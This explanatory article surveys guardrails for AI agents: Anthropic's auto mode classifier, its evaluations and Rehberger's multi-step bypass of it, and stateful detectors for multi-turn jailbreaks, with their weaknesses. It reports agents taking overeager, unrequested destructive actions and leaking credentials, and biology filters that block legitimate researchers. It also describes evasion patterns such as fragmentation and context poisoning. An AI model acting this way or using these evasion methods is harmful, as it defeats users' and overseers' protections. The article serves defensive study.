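A probe checks tool results for attempts to hijack the agent. It covers files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools. If the probe flags a result, it adds a warning before the agent sees it, with instructions to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Unlike the Sanitizer, the probe deletes nothing, so a false alarm does little harm. But hostile text stays in the prompt, and the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning.

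Proposed actions go through up to three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without further checks. So do actions that the user has allowed by a specific rule. Auto mode suspends rules that are too broad, for example one that allows every shell command, because they would let the riskiest actions skip the classifier.
- Edits to files inside the project directory also run unchecked, since a developer can review and undo them with version control.
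- Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier, which ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If the first stage flags the input for blocking, the second processes the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse nearly all the stored computation from the first.

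Anthropic tested the stages on real tool calls by its employees, on a small set of real actions that had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release what the first has flagged. It released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had stopped, but also about 11% of the overeager actions.

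The 17% is the least certain of the three final figures. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they are realistic but not a random sample.

Auto mode doesn't end the run when it blocks a call, because some blocks are wrongful. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a run of 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. The agent receives the refusal and the reason as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands over to the user, or terminates the run if no user is present.

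The classifier also checks work that one agent delegates to another. In the second agent's conversation, the first agent's instruction looks like a user's message and would seem fully authorised. The classifier therefore judges the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews that agent's actions and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

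Fixed rules are a simpler way to guard tool calls. *AgentWall* compares each call with a written policy, in about 0.2 milliseconds on average. In a test of 14 calls, it made the expected decision 13 times. In the other case, it refused a request to delete a temporary folder instead of asking the user for approval, because a rule against erasing the entire disk matched too broadly. Rules like these are easy to inspect, and persuasive wording doesn't affect them. But they don't take into account whether the user asked to delete the folder.

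### What the classifier is not allowed to see

AlignmentCheck reads the agent's whole trace, including its reasoning and, potentially, the attacker's text. By contrast, Anthropic's auto mode classifier sees the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The software removes all tool results and everything the agent writes about its own actions before the classifier runs.

Removing the agent's words from the classifier's input keeps the agent's justifications from influencing the classifier's decision. An agent about to delete a directory may write that the user has implicitly approved the deletion, or that the directory is certainly its own. Even if this is an honest mistake, a classifier that reads it can make the same one.

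Removing the tool results protects the classifier from injections, because an outsider's text enters the conversation through those results. For example, a file might contain an instruction to upload the project's secret keys to a website for "validation", and the agent might comply. With the file removed, the classifier receives the user's request for a bug fix and the agent's attempt to send keys to an unknown address, which is reason enough to block the upload.

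The restricted view also worked better in Anthropic's tests on overeager actions. When the developers added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier's performance fell, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. When they gave it only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

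The drawback is that the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the agent may have looked it up correctly or made it up, and the tool call is the same either way. In the Project X example, the classifier could detect that an address was absent from the user's request, but not whether it came from the company directory or from the attacker's email. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injections. The classifier also cannot detect an agent with bad intentions whose actions look harmless. Detecting such an agent requires monitoring its reasoning separately.

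In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the history of a shared project. The classifier receives the relevant message in such cases but infers permission that the user did not give. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

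Later versions of the classifier get more information, though not from the agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives data on whether an upload's destination is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the system with synthetic attacks. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

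Because of the tiers, many actions never reach the classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, with 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without a check. The researchers counted these as misses. That is harsh, since the designers exempted such edits on purpose and agents in the test often edited files because the expected command was missing. But an edit to a configuration file can have the same effect as the command, and version control helps only if somebody reviews the changes.

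### How the classifier compares with people

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Customers on the Enterprise plan could still choose. To justify the change, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

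The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused just six that the classifier let through. Adding the testers as a second layer behind the classifier, so that no command runs unless both approve it, would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The 13.6% may be too low for people guarding their own machines, but approval figures from real use suggest that it is not wildly off. By August, users were approving 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. They do read some things, because they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, and a person can sensibly judge one plan but not the two hundred commands that follow from it.

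The study also used clearly dangerous commands, so it provides less evidence about borderline cases, where the classifier struggles to tell what the user meant but the person who gave the instruction would know. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

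### Zero successes in 720, and three or four in five

Cat Wu of Anthropic also said publicly that summer that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison. The published evidence came from Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, which prepared 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a comparable review mode of Codex, was 5.83%.

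We can't learn much about auto mode itself from this result. With all approvals switched off and no additional safeguards, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. The models' training had already stopped nearly all of the attacks, so the probe and the classifier had very few left to stop. The review mode made a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without it.

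Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than auto mode or any model in the test. Because ten runs of one scenario are not ten different attacks, the sample size is the 72 scenarios. With no success in any of them, the true share of such scenarios that work could still be as high as 4%.

On 26 August, twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He got an attacker's code to run on the user's machine through a series of steps that each looked harmless. According to the count in Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three and four of five. The true success rate is clearly not zero, but with five runs it could be anywhere from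 about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger stresses that the sample is small.

Both results can be correct. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked on models they weren't designed for. Rehberger looked for one attack that would work on this particular system. A real attacker would do the same, and needs only one. Willison later added that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. A probe that looks for hostile instructions would therefore have had little to detect.

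In a few runs, the agent detected a problem and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. The classifier has no access to the agent's reasons, and without them, shutting down a process looks destructive. A false positive normally leads to one retry, but here it let an attack continue.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley's account of the reply, the company regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier and does not expect it to catch determined attacks built from harmless-looking steps. In this view, the security boundary is the operating system's isolation of the agent and limits on where the agent can send data.

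Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with the advertised 0%. But Anthropic had already taken this position in May, three months before his report, when *How we contain Claude across products* called auto mode one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". The same article gives a good reason. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request has no mismatch to detect when the attacker wrote the request. The Minimizer and the Sanitizer share this weakness because they also treat the user's request as trustworthy.

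In early September, Anthropic removed some categories of action from automatic approval, including certain attempts to get around network restrictions, and added a prompt before the agent first reads a file outside its working directories. Crosley points out that Anthropic did not claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The sandbox remains the recommended protection, but in March Anthropic described sandboxing as high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability. Many of the people who now rely on auto mode by default probably never set up a sandbox.

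## Why does judging each message alone miss attacks spread over a conversation?

Rehberger got past Claude Code's auto mode with a series of steps that each looked harmless. A user can spread a jailbreak over a conversation in the same way, so that no single message warrants blocking. PromptGuard 2 cannot detect such an attack because it is stateless, meaning it judges each text alone and keeps no record of earlier ones. A stateful guardrail keeps a record for the whole session (one conversation or one agent run). AlignmentCheck and the auto mode classifier receive earlier turns, but they compare actions with the user's request, which helps little when the user is the attacker.

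### Harmless turns in a harmful session

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this problem conversational risk accumulation and give it a formal definition. A session is a sequence of turns t₁, t₂, … tₙ, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. A stateless filter gives each turn a risk score g(tᵢ) between 0 and 1, using that turn alone, and has a threshold τ. A stateful filter gives the turn a score G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), which also depends on everything before it, and has its own threshold θ. Risk has accumulated if three conditions hold:

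1. The session as a whole breaks the policy, for instance because the user ends up with forbidden instructions.
2. Every turn looks acceptable alone: the highest g(tᵢ) in the session is below τ.
3. The history gives the problem away: for some stateful score G, the highest value in the session reaches θ.

Whether a session meets the second condition depends on the filter, since a better filter might have caught turn 6. Taken literally, the third condition excludes nothing, because a filter that gave every turn the maximum score would satisfy it. It becomes demanding only if the same score must also stay below θ in harmless sessions, which is the hard part of building a stateful guardrail.

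Mishra and colleagues distinguish five patterns:

- Fragmentation splits a forbidden goal into requests that each look harmless. Other researchers call this a decomposition attack. Each answer is acceptable, but together they amount to something the model would have refused to write.
- Conditioning works on the model's willingness to help. The user keeps rephrasing and escalating a restricted request, and the refusals gradually soften. The evidence is in how the replies change, which no single reply can show.
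- Aggregation concerns disclosures. A person's employer, neighbourhood and working hours may each be harmless to mention, but together they can tell a stranger where to find that person. Privacy researchers have long known the same problem in databases.
- In intent drift, a session starts as routine help and moves towards a forbidden goal through small changes of topic, each of them reasonable.
- In context poisoning, misleading text enters the conversation history, and the model treats it as trustworthy in later turns. This one matters most for agents, because an email that an assistant reads at its second step can still be in the prompt at its fiftieth.

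Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a starting point. Nobody has yet shown that annotators can reliably tell the patterns apart. Their benchmark has sessions for fragmentation, conditioning and aggregation, but not yet for intent drift or context poisoning.

### A running score

The simplest memory is a single number. Suppose that a filter scores each turn as before and also keeps a running total that slowly fades:

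S(t) = 0.9 × S(t − 1) + g(t), starting from S(0) = 0.

At each turn, the filter keeps 90% of its old total and adds the new turn's score. It blocks any single turn that scores 0.5 or more and raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.8. One user is an attacker who has split a forbidden request into pieces that score 0.2 each. Another is a specialist with a legitimate job in a sensitive field, such as toxicology, whose questions score 0.1 each. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any filter of this kind.

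| Turn | Attacker's total (0.2 per turn) | Specialist's total (0.1 per turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.82 (alarm) | 0.41 |
| 10 | | 0.65 |
| 15 | | 0.79 |
| 16 | | 0.81 (alarm) |

The per-turn limit of 0.5 would not have stopped the attacker, however long the conversation went on. Lowering it to 0.2 would stop the attacker immediately, but it would also block anyone else who writes a message that scores 0.2. The running total catches the attacker at turn 5 without blocking those other users for one odd message.

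But the total also catches the specialist at turn 16, even though the specialist is still asking the same kind of question as at turn 1, because the filter has added up weak evidence from sixteen turns. A filter that does this will also flag innocent people who talk about a sensitive subject for long enough.

Tuning can solve part of this problem. When every turn scores g, the total approaches g/(1 − 0.9), or 10g, so any steady score above 0.08 eventually sets off an alarm at 0.8. If the developer raises the alarm level to 1.0, the specialist's total approaches it but never reaches it, and the attacker sets off the alarm at turn 7 instead of turn 5. This works only because the attacker's turns scored higher than the specialist's. If the specialist's questions also score 0.2, the two columns are identical, and no alarm level or rate of fading can separate them.

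Averaging the turns' scores and comparing the result with the per-turn limit would not catch an attack whose turns each stay below that limit. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it, so twenty turns at 0.2 still average 0.2. Corll designed an alternative for firewalls that have to decide without calling a language model. The firewall starts with the score of the most suspicious turn, then adds to it based on the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern and the number of different kinds of pattern. It adds more if the user escalates or keeps repeating a request. Four turns at 0.5 average 0.5, but they score 0.95 in Corll's formula, which is above the blocking threshold of 0.7.

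The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in known jailbreaks, because no public collection of multi-turn injections existed, so a real attacker may be harder to catch. The formula caught nothing in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language throughout, because adding up the turns' scores can't help if the filter gives every turn a zero.

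### Who sets off the false alarms

Corll's false alarms came from people writing role-play or fiction, or discussing what AI systems can do. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, a filter with these rates flags about 13 harmless conversations for each attack it catches.

Mishra and colleagues built a harder test by pairing each harmful session with a harmless one on a similar topic and with the same number of turns, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging sensitive subjects or long conversations. Their hand-built score combined how far the topic had moved, how much the model had disclosed about people and organisations, and whether it was refusing less often. With the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions, the score also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. On aggregation, it did worse than chance. The harmless sessions there were about historical figures such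 as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and they mentioned more real names and places than the harmful sessions did. Detectors that learn from example sessions did far better on the same benchmark, so the problem is this particular score, not the use of conversation history.

Specialists already run into such blocks, though today most come from deliberately cautious filters rather than running totals. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly acknowledges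 that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

A longer history doesn't always settle what a person intends. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted, including biological research whose purpose the users had tried to hide. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that such cases are hard to detect because one request can look legitimate while contributing to a dangerous project, which is the argument for memory. But KEYT reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity, identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts, and could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm. A running score computed in milliseconds will not settle intent in cases where the company's investigators could not.

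The missing information is often outside the conversation. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and proposes answering such queries only for verified users. Anthropic takes the same view of security testing, where the legitimate and criminal versions of a task can differ only in who is doing it and under what authorisation. It now offers vetted biologists less restrictive safeguards, and security professionals whose work is blocked can apply for verified access. In the running example, verification would let the developer give the toxicologist a higher alarm level than an anonymous user. It would not help the student or the novelist who has no institution to vouch for them.

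A milder response to the alarm also helps. Mishra and colleagues recommend that the system first warn the user and ask what they are trying to do, then require extra confirmation, then switch to a more conservative model, and end the session only if the risk persists. After a false alarm, the specialist at turn 16 would then only have to answer one question, though an attacker may lie in response to the same question.

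### Reading each reply together with its request

A developer can gain something from context without scoring a whole session. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are language models trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that attackers could get past both by making the harm visible only when the input and output are read together. Similarly, nobody can judge an ordinary reply such as "yes, the second one" without seeing the question.

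Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the user's prompt, then checks each new batch of tokens as the model writes its reply, together with the conversation that led to it. This needed no special training, because the old input classifier worked well when the researchers also gave it the output.

It needed more compute because a larger model now had to read every reply. The researchers reduced the compute in two further steps and paid testers to attack each version. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

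| System | Compute for the safeguard (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, a small exchange classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient large classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three.

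The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe. While a language model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to produce a score for how harmful the exchange looks so far. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

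The probe's raw score fluctuates from token to token, so the system smooths it with a moving average, which requires storing only one number. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the formula for S(t) above, applied to tokens instead of turns. Here, the smoothing prevents one unusually high token score from blocking a harmless reply, though a sustained run of high scores can still block a reply.

When the probe's smoothed score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores. The probe and the classifier agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, and the combination did better than either alone. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

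The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop, which is correct compared with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers in 2025, but the drop is only about a third compared with the researchers' rebuilt version of that design, in the table's top row. The 0.05% figure is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens. The rate among biologists and chemists is probably much higher, and in one test the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

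Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. None of them found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. One success is too few for a precise comparison, because at the 2025 design's rate the testers would have found only about four in the same number of attempts. The three newer systems, which all read replies in context, give a firmer result when combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with about 19 expected at the 2025 design's rate. The classifiers, target questions and rewards for testers also changed, so reading replies in context may not explain the whole drop.

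Failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every system tested could still be jailbroken, though the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Cunningham and colleagues also didn't measure separately how well the system detects a goal that a user spreads over many turns.

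All of these classifiers guard against misuse by the user, so, like Llama Guard, they would let the attacker's email about Project X through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 treats misuse and prompt injection separately. It describes the safeguards in biology and cybersecurity as aimed at bad actors, and covers prompt injection in separate tests of the model as an agent.

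## How does a guardrail keep track of a conversation?

A running total reduces everything said so far to one number, so a toxicologist and an attacker can end up with the same total. Developers can keep more of the conversation. The main methods differ in what they store, how much work each new turn takes, and what information they lose.

| Method | What it keeps | Work at each new turn | What it loses |
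|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the transcript | Every message | Grows with the conversation | Nothing, though the guard may overlook what matters |
| Sliding window | The latest messages | Constant | Everything before the window |
| Hand-built signals | A few scores and a record of disclosed facts | Small in principle | Anything the designers did not measure |
| Learned state | A fixed list of numbers | Constant | Whatever training did not teach the network to keep |

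### Rereading all or part of the transcript

The most direct method is to give a guard model the whole conversation again after every message. This needs no separate memory, but as with AlignmentCheck, the total amount of text processed grows much faster than the conversation. A transformer, the type of network behind most guard models, also compares every token with every other one. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 messages of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens. Processing them together takes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer, 24 times as many as processing them one by one.

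The extra context improves detection. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a test in which the same detector scored each user message alone, and then together with the user's earlier messages. With the history, the share of attacks it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%, and its false-positive rate fell from 51% to 22%. Most of the benefit was fewer false positives, perhaps because earlier messages often explain one that looks odd alone.

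*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found a similar gain for agents. A language model rated how suspicious an agent's latest action was. When it received only the agent's current message, it caught 78% of decomposition attacks and 82% of prompt injections, while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs. When it received everything up to that message, it caught 94% of decomposition attacks and 99.7% of prompt injections.

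The monitor's instructions also affected the results. A monitor that read the same transcript but rated the intent of the whole conversation caught slightly more decomposition attacks (96%). But it was useless against injections, because it flagged at least 63% of the harmless runs at every threshold. Those runs still contained the attacker's instruction, even though the agent had ignored it. In the Project X example, such a monitor would probably raise an alarm over the attacker's email even if the assistant didn't act on it.

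Cunningham and colleagues' probe avoids reading the conversation a second time, but it needs the protected model's activations, so only someone who runs that model can use it. A developer who rents access to a model can't see its activations, so their guardrail must either reread the conversation or store a smaller record of it.

A sliding window limits how much text the guard processes at once. Like PromptGuard 2, the guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks long input in separate pieces, but its pieces overlap. Each window holds 4,096 tokens and starts 2,048 tokens after the previous one, so an input of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes. The guard processes every token, but never two passages together if they are more than 4,096 tokens apart.

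A simpler version keeps only the latest few turns. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models either the full conversation or the last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, and Llama Guard 4 did clearly worse. The researchers suspect that the harmless opening of a long attack distracts the model. But half of the attacks in this test had seven turns or fewer, so the last five turns contained most of a typical attack. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks spread over fifty turns.

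Hu and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B caught only 36.2% of attacks when it read the last four messages. The short window was probably not the main reason for the low rate, because the same model caught just 37.0%, with a similar false-positive rate, when it examined the entire conversation from three angles and took a majority vote.

Dropping the model's replies also shortens the transcript. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) retrained three guard models on plain lists of the user's messages, which cut the average conversation from about 3,100 tokens to 175. The retrained guards caught the following shares of attacks in a public test set.

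| Guard model | Full conversation | User messages, with hyphens | User messages, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |

Qwen3Guard improved a great deal, but the other two got worse. Qwen3Guard lost most of its recall when numbers replaced the hyphens in front of the messages, even though the content was the same. This suggests that the guards had learned to respond to the format as well as to attacks. Recall alone can also overstate how well a guard works, because a guard can raise it by flagging more inputs, whether or not they are attacks.

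### Three hand-built signals

Mishra and colleagues tested a hand-built score on paired harmful and harmless sessions. The score combines three signals, each meant to detect a different way harm can build up.

The drift signal measures the distance from the user's opening intent. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes one embedding, e₀, for the intent at the start, and another, eₜ, for a summary of the conversation at turn t. The drift is

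S₁(t) = 1 − (e₀ · eₜ) / (‖e₀‖ ‖eₜ‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. S₁ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The disclosure signal comes from a graph of what the model has revealed. The system extracts people, organisations and places from the replies and makes each one a node. For each node it records which attributes the model has disclosed, such as a person's employer or daily schedule. Each attribute adds weight according to its sensitivity: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. The signal is

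S₂(t) = Σₖ wₖ aₖ² / Σₖ wₖᵐᵃˣ,

where wₖ is the weight disclosed so far about entity k, wₖᵐᵃˣ is the most that the model could disclose, and aₖ is the share of the entity's attributes already disclosed. Squaring aₖ makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts.

Suppose the conversation concerns one person. Their name and employer are public, their role is internal, their location and schedule are confidential, and their contact details are restricted. The maximum weight is 0.95. Once the model has disclosed the name, employer and role, S₂ is 0.20 × 0.5² / 0.95, or about 0.05. Disclosing the location and schedule raises S₂ to 0.44, and disclosing the contact details raises it to 1.

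The refusal signal tracks whether the model is giving way. Each reply counts as 1 if it refuses or hedges and 0 if it complies. The system fits a straight line through the values in a recent window, six turns by default, and reverses the sign of the slope:

S₃(t) = −slope(refusals over the window).

Three refusals followed by three compliant replies give a slope of about −0.26, so S₃ is 0.26. A model that always complies or always refuses scores 0, because the signal measures only change. The signal is also slow, because the slope is not very informative until the window fills.

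To combine the signals, the system halves S₁ and passes S₃ through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the combined score is

CRA(t) = 0.35 S̃₁(t) + 0.45 S₂(t) + 0.20 S̃₃(t),

where the tildes mark the rescaled signals, and the system issues a warning at 0.45.

Mishra and colleagues judge this score mainly by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5, while a value near 0 means that the detector almost always scores harmless sessions higher than attacks. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a detector could separate the two groups with a well-chosen threshold.

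On their synthetic benchmark, the weighted sum had an overall AUROC of about 0.60. It detected fragmentation (0.985) and conditioning (1.000) attacks almost perfectly, but it usually scored aggregation attacks lower than harmless conversations (0.159). Changing the weights helped only partly. On a later version of the benchmark with five types of attack, the best combination reached 0.784, with 95% of the weight on the refusal signal and none on drift.

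Small changes to hand-set constants can also have abrupt effects. In Corll's formula for firewalls, raising the reward for persistence from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole category of attacks crossed the blocking threshold at once.

The signals also saved little computation in practice. In an 8-turn conversation, they took 73 milliseconds per turn, while the smallest Llama Guard 3 model in the same benchmark read a complete 8-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. In a 128-turn conversation, the signals took 1,743 milliseconds per turn, because the software recomputed them over the growing history. A better implementation could update them instead.

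### CRA-Net, a network that combines the signals

A weighted sum treats a rise in drift the same way whether or not the model is also disclosing more. CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small recurrent network (about 52,000 parameters) that stores a list of numbers and updates it at every turn. At each turn, the network receives the three signals along with the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned entities, an estimate of whether the reply is a refusal, and the score from an ordinary single-turn filter. It outputs the probability that the session is unsafe.

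During training, every turn carries the label of its whole session, and later turns count for more. The network could learn a shortcut, such as treating long sessions as attacks. To prevent this, Mishra and colleagues added a second output that predicts the number of turns from the network's state. Training adjusts the network to make this prediction fail, which reduces the information about length in the state. A variant, CRA-Net DA, does the same with the type of attack.

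CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the first version of the benchmark. Its score fell to 0.829 when a language model reworded the templates behind the sessions, so the network had partly learned quirks of the original wording. CRA-Net DA scored 0.919 on both versions.

### DeepContext, a learned memory of the messages

CRA-Net still depends on measurements that people designed. DeepContext learns from the messages themselves, and its memory does not grow with the conversation. It works in three steps:

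1. A small language model turns the user's new message into an embedding, eₜ, which gives more weight to words that matter for detecting attacks.
2. A gated recurrent unit, a standard type of recurrent network, combines this embedding with the state left over from earlier turns.
3. A classifier receives the updated state and the new embedding side by side, and outputs the probability of an attack.

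The state, hₜ, is a list of 2,048 numbers. The update rule is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ,

where ⊙ means that the multiplication happens number by number. The network first computes a proposed new state, h̃ₜ, from the message and part of the old state. It also computes zₜ, a list of values between 0 and 1. Where zₜ is near 0, the old number survives, and where it is near 1, the proposed one replaces it. A running total fades at the same rate whatever the user writes, whereas this network learns what to keep and what to overwrite, depending on the message.

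In the third step, the embedding reaches the classifier directly as well as through the state. The direct path is meant to catch blatant single-message attacks, which might otherwise get lost among many harmless turns. On a set of single-message jailbreaks, DeepContext caught every attack, with a precision of 95%.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. Its F1 score was 0.84. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The closest competitors, PromptGuard 2 and IBM's Granite Guardian, each scored 0.67. Albrethsen and colleagues describe the competing guards as stateless, but Granite Guardian's 0.67 matches its result when it was given a window of five turns. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics chip, compared with 4 for PromptGuard 2 and 125 for Granite Guardian.

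DeepContext's recall of 0.83 and precision of 0.86 imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. At that rate, if one conversation in a thousand is an attack, it would raise about 42 false alarms for each attack it catches.

There are other reasons to be cautious. The researchers work for Highflame, a vendor of AI security software, and assembled the test themselves. A third of the attacks came from datasets that had also supplied training examples, though the examples themselves were different. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four, so a detector could do better than chance just by flagging long conversations.

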